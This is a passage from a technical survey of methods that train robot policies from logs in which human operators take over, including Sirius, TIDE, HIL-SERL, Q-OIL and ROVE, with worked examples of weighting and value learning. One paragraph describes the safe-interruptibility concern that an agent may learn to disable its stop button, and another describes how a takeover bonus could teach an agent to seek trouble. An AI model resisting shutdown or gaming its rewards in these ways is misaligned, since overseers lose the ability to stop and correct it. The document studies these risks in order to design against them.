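| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps equal | 74.7% | not tested |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These figures use the best saved version of the policy from each training run, so they are all somewhat high. Each method collected its own data, and a better policy may lead to better data. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the data, Mandlekar and colleagues trained each method on the final datasets that the others had collected. On the threading task, balancing beat equal weights by 7, 10 and 1 points on the three datasets. Training with equal weights achieved 86.0 per cent using the data collected with IWR and 74.7 per cent using the data collected with equal weights, so the choice of data mattered at least as much as the choice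 of weights.

On the coffee task, IWR beat HG-DAgger by 16 points on both datasets. There was no equal-weight comparison on this task, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from balancing and how much from keeping the autonomous steps.

### Sirius and the steps before a takeover

Liu and colleagues divide the data more finely in their system, Sirius. It has separate classes for demonstrations, corrective actions, the 15 autonomous steps before each takeover, and all other autonomous steps. If class $c$ makes up a share $P(c)$ of the log and the designer wants it to have a share $P^*(c)$ of the training weight, each of its steps gets the weight

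$$w = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}.$$

Sirius sets $P^*$ to 1/2 for corrective actions and to 0 for the steps before a takeover. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the other autonomous steps get the rest. The table shows the weights that this rule and the earlier ones give for an invented log, scaled to average 1 under each rule.

| Class | Share of the log | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
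| Demonstrations | 10% | 4 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Corrective actions | 15% | 4 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Last 15 autonomous steps before a takeover | 5% | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Other autonomous steps | 70% | 0 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

In the lane example, this rule improves behaviour at the centre, which balancing could not do. In about 77 per cent of cycles, the step on which the car drifts from the centre is among the last 15 autonomous steps, so Sirius deletes it. Sirius also deletes some steps on which the car held its position, but a smaller proportion of them. The learned drift rate at the centre falls from 10 to about 4 per cent, and the car spends 94 per cent of its time at the centre when driving alone.

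This works because the agent usually stays at the centre, so good examples remain after the deletion. If the agent always made the same mistake in some state, deleting the mistake would leave no examples for that state.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a column and hanging a wrench on a hook, and on two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They started with 30 to 80 demonstrations and completed three rounds. They report that success improved by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on real robots over the best earlier methods. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method and 32 trials, so a success rate of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. IWR collected its own data in this comparison, so the gap between it and Sirius again reflects both the weights and the data.

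The comparison with equal weights is cleaner because both methods used the data collected with Sirius. Sirius did much better than equal weighting, and it also outperformed a reinforcement-learning method that received the same data, a reward for success and extra rewards based on the takeovers.

Liu and colleagues also varied the weights on first-round data from the simulated tasks. Success was highest when corrective actions had half of the total weight, and it fell when their share was larger or smaller. Removing the special treatment of any one class also reduced success. These results support using one half for those tasks, but another value could work better for a log with more or fewer bottlenecks.

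### Limited memory

Deployment data keep growing, so Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the software can store only 500 runs. This was about 15 per cent of the data for the nut task and 30 per cent for the wrench task. They compared five rules for deciding which runs to discard first:

- those with the fewest takeovers
- those with the most takeovers
- the oldest
- the newest
- a random selection

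Discarding the runs with the fewest takeovers was the only rule that matched or beat keeping everything, and training took half as long to reach a 90 per cent success rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that this rule keeps the largest number of corrective actions, and that runs with many takeovers cover a wider range of states.

Sirius gives corrective actions half of the total weight no matter how many there are, so the rule does not increase their overall influence. It does give the learner more distinct corrections. It also changes which autonomous steps remain, leaving mostly those from runs in which a human also intervened.

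The rule could cause problems when there are several overseers. In the lane example, A takes over more often than B, so if the software stored runs of equal length from both, it would mostly discard B's runs. But only B lets the car reach offset 3, so the rule would tend to remove the only labels for the most dangerous state. Liu and colleagues used one operator per task, so their experiments could not reveal this problem.

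### Telling the policy who acted

In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the source of an action an input to the policy. Their system, TIDE, predicts 50 actions at a time. During training, it labels each 50-step chunk by whether a person or the policy produced it, and drops chunks that mix the two. When the robot acts alone, TIDE always sets the label to "human".

This avoids the averaging at offset 1, because the only example there with the human label is steering back. The agent's holding and drifting have the other label, so the autonomous chunks can help only through what the network shares between the labels, such as how to recognise an object. At the centre, A supplies no human chunk, so TIDE has to rely on demonstrations there, as HG-DAgger does.

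TIDE also balances its data by taking five-sixths of its training samples from supervised runs, split equally between human and autonomous chunks, and the rest from demonstrations. In a task that required inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, people controlled only 1,432 of 38,839 steps. If the equal split also held for individual steps, each human step would count about 26 times as much as an autonomous one.

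The rule against mixed chunks is another source of selection. The robot runs at 30 steps a second, so a takeover shorter than 1.7 seconds supplies no human chunk. Chunks that begin in the 49 steps before a takeover are also mixed, and dropping them removes much of the data from just before the takeover. The window in Sirius has a similar effect, but Gu and colleagues add no separate window for this purpose.

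Gu and colleagues tested TIDE, which updates the policy while the operator is still supervising, on four real tasks with a two-armed robot. Each session took less than an hour. In 20 unassisted runs per task, the TIDE policy made more progress than one trained on a matching amount of extra demonstrations. But a policy trained in the same way after collection had finished did about as well, so updating during the session made improvements available sooner without clearly improving the final policy.

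An ablation on the bit task tested the source label more directly. TIDE completed 80 per cent of the task's steps on average, compared with 65 per cent without the label and 67.5 per cent when the only new data were human chunks. The task has two steps, picking up the bit and inserting it, and these figures correspond to 32, 26 and 27 completed steps out of 40. The differences are encouraging, but they are small and come from one task, and Gu and colleagues did not repeat the training sessions to measure how much results vary.

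TIDE also stores a run only if the operator confirms that it succeeded, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge may introduce selection bias. If a bit rolls out of reach, TIDE discards the whole run, including any good corrections made before that. The stored data therefore overrepresent problems that a person could fix.

### Later tests of the older methods

*ARMADA* (2025) reran Sirius on real robots. Over three evaluation rounds, its own method improved success by 25.9 per cent on average, more than four times the improvement from Sirius. Sirius hardly helped with hanging a mug or folding a towel.

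Much of this difference may come from the data, because ARMADA also rewinds the robot from failures that are hard to recover from. For example, a mug that has fallen on its side is difficult even for a person to hang. Without rewinding, ARMADA's gains were noticeably smaller. Reweighting can only emphasise good corrections that are already in the data, so it can't make up for those a person was unable to make.

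Korkmaz and Bıyık, who also compared MILE with IWR and Sirius, point out that IWR and Sirius still copy the agent's own actions, only with different weights. Rerunning an older method for comparison can also change it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave Sirius frequent updates and their own network architecture to fit their experiment. Results from such reruns are therefore better evidence about the weighting idea than about the original system.

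### Weights for covariate shift

The formula for Sirius's weights comes from importance sampling, a way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. But the weights don't correct covariate shift. For that, the two distributions have to be distributions of states. Let $p_{\text{train}}(s)$ be the share of training steps in state $s$, $p_{\text{target}}(s)$ the share of time that the agent will spend there when it runs alone, and $\ell(s)$ the policy's expected error in that state. Then

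$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_{\text{target}}}[\ell(s)] = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_{\text{train}}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{target}}(s)}{p_{\text{train}}(s)}\,\ell(s)\right].$$

The correct weight for covariate shift is the share of time the agent will spend in a state divided by that state's share of the training steps. If the agent will spend 20 per cent of its time in a state that supplies 5 per cent of the training steps, each of those steps needs a weight of 4.

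In Sirius, $P^*$ reflects the designer's choice of whose actions the agent should imitate, not a forecast of what the agent will encounter. Sirius gives corrective actions half of the weight, even though an agent acting alone encounters none.

A state-density weight is the same for every action recorded in a state. At offset 1, it multiplies the ten autonomous steps and the corrective action by the same number, so the learner would still steer back only 9 per cent of the time. Class weights change this percentage because they depend on who acted.

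State-density weights matter when the learner can't fit every state well, because they direct its limited capacity to the states it will visit most. This is why reweighting helps in the "Goldilocks" regime that Spencer and colleagues describe. It does little for a learner that has plenty of data and can fit each state separately.

To compute the weights, we need to know which states the new policy will visit. Those states depend on the policy, which depends on the weights, so we have to alternate between training the policy and running it. Takeovers change the states that follow, so the policy must run without an overseer, which usually requires a simulator.

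Counting visits to each state doesn't work when the states are camera images, so one standard solution is to train a classifier to distinguish training states from target states. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a state an 80 per cent probability of coming from the target set, the estimated weight is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. Errors in the classifier's probabilities lead to errors in the weights.

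Large weights also make training noisier. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labels come from states where the agent will spend 20 per cent of its time, so each of those labels needs a weight of 20. By the standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the 1,000 weighted labels are equivalent to about 215 equally weighted ones. If $p_{\text{train}}(s)$ is zero in a state that the agent will visit, no finite weight can correct for the missing data.

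### Missing states, hidden factors and wrong labels

A's log has no steps at offset 3, so reweighting it cannot teach the car what to do there. Late takeovers leave a similar gap. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the overseer takes over just before a robot would hit a tree, and giving that correction more weight only makes the agent better at swerving late.

Reweighting also can't make up for information that the agent lacks. At the junction with the hidden pedestrian, balancing the classes makes the clone brake on half of its visits. In 1,000 visits, it stops for about 100 of the 200 pedestrians and brakes needlessly about 400 times. Other weights change how often it brakes, but they can't make it brake at a higher rate when a pedestrian is there than when the road is empty.

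Reweighting can remove wrong labels if something identifies them. Class weights don't identify them and can make the problem worse. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, some human segments moved away from the goal, and IWR and Sirius would weight these as highly as good corrections. One response is to filter the data by estimated quality. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, includes a baseline that discards segments with a low estimated advantage over the agent's usual behaviour, while its version of HG-DAgger treats every corrective action as good.

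*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores each chunk of actions by its consequences, whoever produced it. The method builds a graph that links consecutive states in a run, as well as states from different runs that look alike from all three cameras and have the same gripper position. The shortest path from a state to a successful ending estimates how many steps remain.

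A chunk gets no weight if it fails to reduce the remaining distance by a minimum amount, or if it moves too far backwards along the way. Otherwise its weight is

$$w = 1 + 0.5 \tanh(20\,\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gain in progress on a scale from 0 to 1. A gain of 0.05 gives a weight of 1.38. Pulling a jammed part back out can count as progress, even though the part moves away from its goal, provided that another run recorded a successful route from there.

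Li and colleagues compared these progress weights with equal weights for all steps, using three robot models on a graphics card installation task. After three rounds, the success rate was 92 per cent with progress weights and 63 per cent with equal weights for the first model, 93 and 55 per cent for the second, and 35 and 14 per cent for the third. The gain is large, but they did not test IWR or Sirius, so the experiment doesn't show how much better progress weights are than class weights.

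Their analysis does provide a check on Sirius's rule for the steps before a takeover. On an assembly task, autonomous segments just before takeovers received 42 per cent of the average weight of normal segments. This supports reducing the weight of these segments but suggests that setting it to zero discards some useful actions.

The graph can wrongly link two states that look alike but differ in a way the cameras can't detect, which makes a bad action look like progress. The method also can't teach a recovery that nobody has completed, because a state with no recorded route to success gets a weight of zero.

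## Off-policy reinforcement learning on mixed human and agent data

Reinforcement learning uses rewards, so it can in principle learn from the agent's mistakes as well as the overseer's corrections. But both the agent and the overseer contributed to the rewards in a takeover log, and the agent's contribution is hard to separate.

Give the lane example a reward of −100 for a crash and 0 for every other step. Under overseer A the car never crashes, so every return in the log is 0. Alone, the agent crashes after 40 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are:

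| Offset | Return in A's log | Value when the agent drives alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (centre) | 0 | −69 |
| 1 | 0 | −76 |
| 2 | 0 | −83 |
| 3 | never visited | −92 |

The middle column is correct for the agent and A as a team. Anyone who plans to remove A needs the right-hand column.

### Whose next action counts

Many value-learning methods update $Q$ one step at a time. They add the reward just received to the current estimate for the next state, and move $Q(s_t, a_t)$ towards the total, which is called the target. Two classic algorithms differ only in the next action that they assume:

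$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Sarsa:}\quad & r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \\
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a).
\end{aligned}$$

Sarsa is an on-policy method. It uses the action the machine took next, so it learns the value of whatever behaviour produced the data. Q-learning is off-policy because it uses the best available next action, whether or not anybody took it.

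In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, rain leads to a shutdown on half of the robot's trips outside. If we ignore discounting, Sarsa averages the rewards of 1 for a dry trip and 0 for a wet one, so it values going outside at 0.5. Sorting boxes inside is worth 0.6, so the robot stays in. Q-learning values going outside at 1 because it uses the value of the best action there, which is carrying a box.

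Orseau and Armstrong proved in 2016 that Q-learning converges to the best policy for a world without interruptions, even when the agent is interrupted during training. Sarsa does too if its target is changed to use the action the agent would have chosen next instead of the one the person imposed. The motive, according to the research institute MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), is that an agent that expects to lose reward when somebody stops it may learn to prevent this, for example by disabling the stop button. RLIF, by contrast, is designed to teach the agent to avoid takeovers.

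The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions. Suppose that on the $n$th visit to a state the agent explores with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the person lets it act with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. It then carries out an exploratory action with probability $1/n$, so the expected number of exploratory actions grows without limit, as the proof requires. But it grows very slowly, reaching about 7 after 1,000 visits and 14 after a million. If both probabilities fell as $1/n$ instead, the expected number would never exceed 1.7, and the guarantee would fail.

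Overseer A breaks the condition completely by always taking over at offset 2. Q-learning on A's log gives every recorded action a value of 0. This is correct for a perfect driver, who can always steer back. But it means steering back and drifting outward have the same value, and the log doesn't include the only action that leads straight to a crash, which is drifting outward at offset 3.

### What the gate removes

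A driver with both hands near the wheel may react to the agent's action as well as to the state. Let $g(s,a)$ be the probability that the overseer blocks action $a$ in state $s$. The agent proposes $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the proposal survives with probability $1 - g(s,a)$. The autonomous steps in the log therefore contain each action in proportion to

$$\pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl(1 - g(s,a)\bigr).$$

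When the overseer blocks a proposal, their own action takes its place. Adding up the two ways in which the machine can come to execute $a$ gives the behaviour policy

$$\mu(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\bigl(1 - g(s,a)\bigr) + \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s) \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, g(s,b).$$

Suppose that in some state the agent holds its position with probability 0.9 and drifts outward with probability 0.1. The overseer blocks 5 per cent of the holds and 80 per cent of the drifts, and steers back after every block.

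| Action | Agent's probability | Share of executed steps | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 90% | 85.5% | 1.05 |
| Drift outward | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| Steer back | 0% | 12.5% | 0 |

Only 2.3 per cent of the autonomous steps are drifts, so the agent looks more than four times as careful as it is. The last column contains the standard correction, which weights each step by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}.$$

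With a weight of 5, the 2 per cent of drifts count as 10 per cent again. (To evaluate a new policy on old data, one puts the new policy in the numerator.)

The denominator of the importance weight depends on the overseer's policy and on the gate $g(s,a)$, the probability that the overseer blocks action $a$ in state $s$. Both are unknown in human-gated collection. If the log records who acted, the overseer's policy is no longer needed. An analyst can then give corrective actions a weight of 0, because the agent alone would never hand over control, and give autonomous steps a weight of $1/(1 - g(s,a))$. Estimating the gate still requires a model of the overseer, and a log that omits blocked proposals contains little data for fitting one. If the overseer always blocks some action, $1 - g$ is 0 and the weight is undefined.

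Even with a known gate, the weights soon become unusable. A takeover in the middle of a run changes everything after it, so the weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios for all its steps. Suppose the overseer takes over with a probability of one in eleven on each step, whatever the agent does. Each autonomous step then has a ratio of 1.1, and a run of 100 steps without a takeover has a weight of

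$$1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800.$$

Only one run in 13,800 lasts that long without a takeover. The estimate is right on average, but it is zero until the data include such a run and very large when they do.

A common compromise is to clip the ratios, which means replacing any ratio above a limit $c$ with $c$. The learner then evaluates a policy whose action probabilities are proportional to

$$\min\bigl(c\,\mu(a \mid s),\; \pi(a \mid s)\bigr).$$

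With $c = 2$ in the example, the drifts count for 4 per cent and the holds for 90, so the agent appears to drift 4.3 per cent of the time. With $c = 1$, the figure returns to 2.3 per cent. Clipping controls the variance, but it brings back the bias for the agent's most dangerous actions, because the overseer blocked those most often and they have the largest ratios.

### Learning from single steps

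One-step targets avoid most of this difficulty. If a car brakes in a given state, the reward and the next state don't depend on who pressed the pedal, provided that the state includes everything relevant. A corrective action is therefore valid evidence about $Q(s,a)$ for that action, without any ratio. The learner only has to use the agent's own choice for the next action:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

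The same change makes Sarsa safe under interruption. The critic estimates $Q$, and a second network, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimated values.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) turned this scheme into RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), which several takeover systems build on. RLPD starts with a fixed store of earlier data, which can come from experts or poor policies, and adds the agent's own experience as it learns. Each training batch is half old data and half new. If the store holds 2,000 old steps and the agent has since recorded 20,000, each old step appears ten times as often as a new one. Results changed little when Ball and colleagues varied the proportion, and equal halves gave the best compromise between speed and stability.

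On 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods. Its score on a door-opening task was 2.5 times the previous best, and it solved six maze tasks with less than a third of the usual experience. These experiments included no human takeovers, so they show that the algorithm can use data from another policy but don't test whether it can handle a log whose contents depend on the agent's failures.

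### Actions that nobody has tried

The target for one step contains $Q(s', a')$, but the log may have no example of the agent's action $a'$ in state $s'$. Under overseer A, this happens at the start of every takeover. When the car reaches offset 2, the log contains only "steer back", so the critic has to extrapolate to estimate what would have followed if the agent had held its position or drifted further.

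Such guesses tend to be too high, because the actor favours actions with high estimates, including those whose values are overestimated. The errors can also compound. Suppose the critic rates an untried next action 5 per cent above the recorded one. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round of updates multiplies the value by $1.05 \times 0.99 \approx 1.04$, so after 100 rounds it has grown 48-fold although no reward has changed.

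RLPD's main defence is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic to a fixed size before the last layer. If $w$ is the vector of weights in that layer, then

$$|Q(s,a)| \le \|w\|$$

for every action, including untried ones. The bound prevents runaway values, but an estimate inside it can still be wrong. Ball and colleagues tested the effect on robot-hand tasks by cutting the stored data from 500 runs to the 22 that people had demonstrated. RLPD still beat earlier work, and without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the tasks.

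RLPD also trains ten critics. A related remedy is to take the lower of two critics' estimates when computing the target, and GAINS discards the highest estimates for a similar reason. Ball and colleagues found that taking the lower estimate was too cautious on the hardest maze and on a walking humanoid, and made results worse.

Stronger remedies keep the learner close to the data. *ROVE* describes two: conservative Q-learning, which penalises over-optimistic values, and implicit Q-learning, which never evaluates an action outside the data. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) warns that offline training can leave a policy too cautious to explore when the data have limited coverage. Many actions are missing from a takeover log because the overseer blocked them, so caution towards untried actions will often be right. But the same caution also discourages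 good actions that the agent never proposed.

Ball and colleagues prefer the milder remedy because their agent can try an overrated action and learn its actual value. This argument is weaker when an overseer can intervene. If the critic overrates drifting outward at offset 2 and A takes over there every time, the log never includes the poor result that would correct the critic.

### HIL-SERL and its two buffers

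*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested HIL-SERL, the best-known takeover system built on RLPD, on physical robots. A person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and engineers train a classifier to recognise success from camera images. The reward is 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for needless gripper movements. The robot then practises while an operator watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse.

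HIL-SERL keeps the data in two stores, or buffers. The demonstration buffer holds the demonstrations and the corrective actions, and the other buffer holds every step from the practice runs. Each training batch draws half its steps from each, so corrective actions can appear through either. With 2,000 demonstration steps, 2,000 corrective steps and 8,000 autonomous ones, the shares of training come out as follows:

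| Kind of step | Share of all steps | Share of training | Weight relative to an autonomous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 17% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Corrective | 17% | 35% | 3.5 |
| Autonomous | 67% | 40% | 1 |

These weights resemble those of Intervention Weighted Regression, but in HIL-SERL they determine which outcomes the critic learns most accurately. HIL-SERL doesn't train the policy to copy the overseer, so the robot can settle on a different action if the critic assigns it a higher value.

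HIL-SERL reached 100 per cent success on every task, usually measured over 100 trials. Training took one to two and a half hours, except for fitting a timing belt, which took six. Imitation baselines, mostly HG-DAgger policies trained with the same number of runs and a similar amount of human takeover, averaged 49.7 per cent. HIL-SERL's robots were also faster, at 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6, because discounting rewards earlier success, whereas an imitator copies the operator's pace.

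| Task | HIL-SERL | Same method, no takeovers | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 100% | 48% | 29% |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 100% | 0% | 41% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 100% | 100% | 46% |

The version without takeovers received 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number, so a shortage of demonstrations doesn't explain the gap on the first two tasks. Takeovers seem to have added human data in states that the robot reached by its own mistakes. They made no difference to pan flipping, where Luo and colleagues consider takeovers impractical for the imitation baseline too.

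Other groups have found HIL-SERL harder to train. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, measured an average success rate of 84 per cent for HIL-SERL on five tasks, with people in control 54 per cent of the time. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced AutoSERL, which replaces the operator with automatic corrections derived from one demonstration. On five of six tasks, it needed no more time than HIL-SERL to reach 100 per cent. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, however, AutoSERL averaged 74 per cent, less than HIL-SERL. Each group was promoting its own method, and the robots and tasks differed, so HIL-SERL's original result of 100 per cent is probably close to what it achieves with expert operators on tasks they have prepared well.

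### Credit for a rescue

Luo and colleagues also warn operators that repeated long takeovers ending in success make the critic overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. At that stage, nearly all the rewards in the data come after a person has finished the task. The critic learns that the states in a takeover are valuable and extends this value to the agent's untested actions in those states. One-step updates then propagate the value back to the mistake that made the takeover necessary.

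Suppose an arm grips a plug badly, and the operator takes over and inserts it 50 steps after the grip. With a discount factor of 0.98, the logged return for the bad grip is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. A good grip that leads to success in 20 steps has a return of 0.67, so the critic can still learn to assign it a higher value. But if the agent can't recover from the bad grip on its own, that grip's true value is close to 0, and any alternative with a value between 0 and 0.36 will wrongly look worse. The estimate of 0.36 becomes accurate only once the agent has learned to recover as the operator did.

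In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove this undeserved credit. Their method, PACT, works backwards from each takeover:

1. A small network, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates how far the task has progressed. PACT looks for a drop in progress before the takeover and marks the steps from there until progress resumes, or until the overseer steps in.
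2. At the first takeover step, it compares the critic's values for the overseer's action and the agent's. If the critic prefers the agent's action, the difference is the size of the error, $A$.
3. It subtracts part of $A$ from the target of every marked step, rising from 5 per cent at the start of the segment to 100 per cent at the end.
4. It also trains the actor to move towards the overseer's action and away from the agent's.

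PACT averaged 82.5 per cent success on five real tasks, compared with 58.0 for HIL-SERL, and the overseer's share of steps fell from 47 to 32 per cent. On the insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90 per cent for the full method, 80 without the fourth step and 60 without the correction to the critic. The correction therefore seems useful, though this ablation covers only one task.

The evidence that PACT makes the values more accurate is weaker. In the marked segments, HIL-SERL's critic exceeded the recorded return by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the task, while PACT's fell below it by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT was further from the recorded return on four of the five tasks. But that return includes the overseer's rescue, so it is too high for an agent working alone, and the experiments don't show by how much. PACT also makes no correction when the critic already rates the overseer's action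 above the agent's, even if it overvalues both, and its progress estimate can mislead on tasks that involve repeating movements or going backwards.

### Rewarding takeovers without inviting them

Q-OIL, the algorithm by Teegavarapu and colleagues, uses takeovers to guide exploration. In their study of eight people, corrections were often poor, so Q-OIL treats a corrective action as a promising suggestion and adds a small bonus $b$ to the reward of each takeover step.

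With one critic, this would be dangerous. Let $b = 0.025$, the value used for most of the experiments, and let success be worth 1. As the agent learns to copy the corrections, a takeover of 20 steps adds up to

$$0.025 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{20}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 0.46$$

to the value of the state where it begins, and nearly as much to the mistake just before it. A takeover that never ended would be worth 2.5, more than completing the task. The agent would learn to get into trouble.

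Q-OIL therefore trains two critics. The task critic learns from the ordinary reward alone. The optimistic critic adds the bonus, but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

$$\begin{aligned}
y_{\text{task}} &= r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a') \\
y_{\text{optimistic}} &= r + b \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{takeover}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a').
\end{aligned}$$

The actor follows the optimistic critic. A corrective action now gains 0.025 in the state where the overseer used it, and the step before the takeover gains nothing. The actor also partly copies corrective actions through a cloning loss with a weight of about 0.1.

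In a toy test on a 20-by-20 grid with an unreliable expert, a single critic spread the bonus over every visited square and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose towards the goal. On simulated manipulation tasks, Q-OIL's success stayed steady for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus increased.

Using two critics stops the bonus from propagating to earlier steps, but it doesn't remove the credit for a rescue, because the task critic still propagates the task reward from the end of a rescued run, as in HIL-SERL.

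Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus causes no lasting bias, because takeovers become rarer as the agent improves and soon make up a negligible share of the data. This is true of the log as a whole, but perhaps not of a difficult state where most of the recorded steps are corrective. In such a state, a bonus as small as 0.025 does little harm, but it can make the agent prefer a correction that wastes two steps, because each wasted step near the goal lowers the value by about 1 per cent.

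In the ranking study with four human overseers, Q-OIL learned faster than the other methods and needed fewer corrections. HIL-SERL was among the methods that learned almost nothing in the time allowed, although it might have caught up later. A single overseer then supervised three tasks on a real robot arm, where Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than the other methods and required almost 30 per cent less human effort.

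The tests on two-armed robots compared Q-OIL with the same system without the bonus, which isolates the new idea best:

| Task | Measure | Without bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a bag pocket | Success in 30 trials | 0% | 50% |
| Put a bottle in a bag pocket | Takeovers in training | 36 | 17 |
| Pour coffee beans from a tube | Success in 10 trials | 30% | 70% |

The difference on the bag task is far too large to be due to chance in the trials, but Teegavarapu and colleagues seem to have trained each system only once per task, so it could still be due to chance in training. Ten trials are too few to draw firm conclusions about the pouring task. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest overseers. With a simulated overseer who always succeeded, most methods did well and HG-DAgger was competitive.

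Q-OIL rewards the takeover, while RLIF penalises the step before it. The two signals are compatible, and *Res-HIL* (2026) uses something close to both. It adjusts the reward based on when takeovers happen, and it trains a small correction on top of a fixed policy directly from the overseer's actions.

### Corrections of mixed quality

Poor corrections are a larger problem on humanoid robots, where an operator in a motion-capture suit has to match the robot's posture before taking over. *ROVE* describes operators who hesitate, pull the robot's hand back or continue from a pose that is about to fail. It divides each run with a takeover into an autonomous part, an adaptation stage while the operator gets used to the robot's posture, and a recovery stage that begins once the operator makes steady progress.

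*ROVE* gives a reward of −1 per step, 0 at success, and −500 if the agent fails or when the adaptation stage ends. The agent's steps before the takeover are therefore valued about as low as a failure, even though the operator went on to finish the task, while the recovery keeps its good value. This is a blunter way than PACT's to keep those earlier steps from getting credit for the rescue.

To learn from the better recoveries, *ROVE* replaces the average return with an expectile, which gives a weight of $\tau$ to outcomes above the estimate and $1 - \tau$ to those below. Suppose half the recoveries from some state take 20 steps and half take 100. The average value is −60. With $\tau = 0.9$, the estimate $v$ satisfies

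$$0.9\,(-20 - v) = 0.1\,(v + 100),$$

so $v = -28$. A quick recovery now scores slightly above the estimate and a slow one far below it. This is sensible if the difference is skill. If the quick recoveries were lucky, −28 is more than the agent can expect.

*ROVE*'s critic estimates the value of states, not of actions, so it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. The method labels the 30 per cent of action sequences with the largest estimated gain as good and the rest as bad. It trains the policy on both with their labels, so poor corrections stay in the data as examples of what to avoid. During deployment, it steers the policy towards sequences of the good kind.

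After three rounds of collection, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent at erasing marks from a whiteboard (20 trials) and from 57 to 87 per cent at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials). HG-DAgger's policy did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated, as the operators had. This result is the clearest evidence here from real robots that copying every correction can make a policy worse.

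The placement of the penalty may also matter. When *ROVE* moved it to the start of the takeover, so that the fumbling counted as part of the recovery, success on the whiteboard fell from 65 to 50 per cent. This is a difference of three successes in 20 trials, so the direction is plausible but the size is uncertain. Both figures come from a version that summed rewards over 50 steps instead of the usual 16, which by itself had lowered success from 80 to 65 per cent. Those sums run across the takeover without importance ratios, so longer ones include more of the operator's behaviour.

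### What value learning can't recover

In the lane example, a takeover penalty stands in for the value of the agent continuing without help. Suppose the learner treats each of A's takeovers as the end of the run, with a final value of $X$. The values at the centre and at offset 1 become $0.82X$ and $0.91X$. If $X$ is −83, both match the values for the agent driving alone. But −83 is the value of continuing from offset 2 without help, which is never observed because A always takes over there.

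Any penalty other than $X$ is a guess that affects the agent's decisions. With the right $X$, moving from the centre to offset 1 raises the expected penalty by about 7. With RLIF's penalty of 1, the increase is 0.08, and with *ROVE*'s penalty of 500 it is 41. If the move saved time worth a reward of 5, the agent trained with $X$ would stay in the centre, the one trained with a penalty of 1 would move, and the one trained with a penalty of 500 would stay even for a reward of 40.

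Letting the agent continue alone would supply the missing number in settings where failure does little harm. The system by Lin and colleagues regularly withholds automatic help from the agent for stretches of each run. It lengthens these stretches when the agent keeps up with a demonstration and shortens them after a safety failure. They measure the agent's own ability while it trains, but a human can still stop the robot, so the worst outcomes remain unrecorded.

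The one-step argument fails when the human acts on hidden information, because the result of an action then depends on who chose it. Importance weights don't correct this. At the junction with the unseen pedestrian, an analyst who knows only that the takeover rate is 20 per cent gives each of the 800 autonomous visits a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$. The weighted log then represents 1,000 visits on which the agent drove on without a collision, although 200 of them would have ended in one if nobody had taken over. Two critics, expectiles and layer normalisation don't help either, because they rely on the same 800 safe outcomes.
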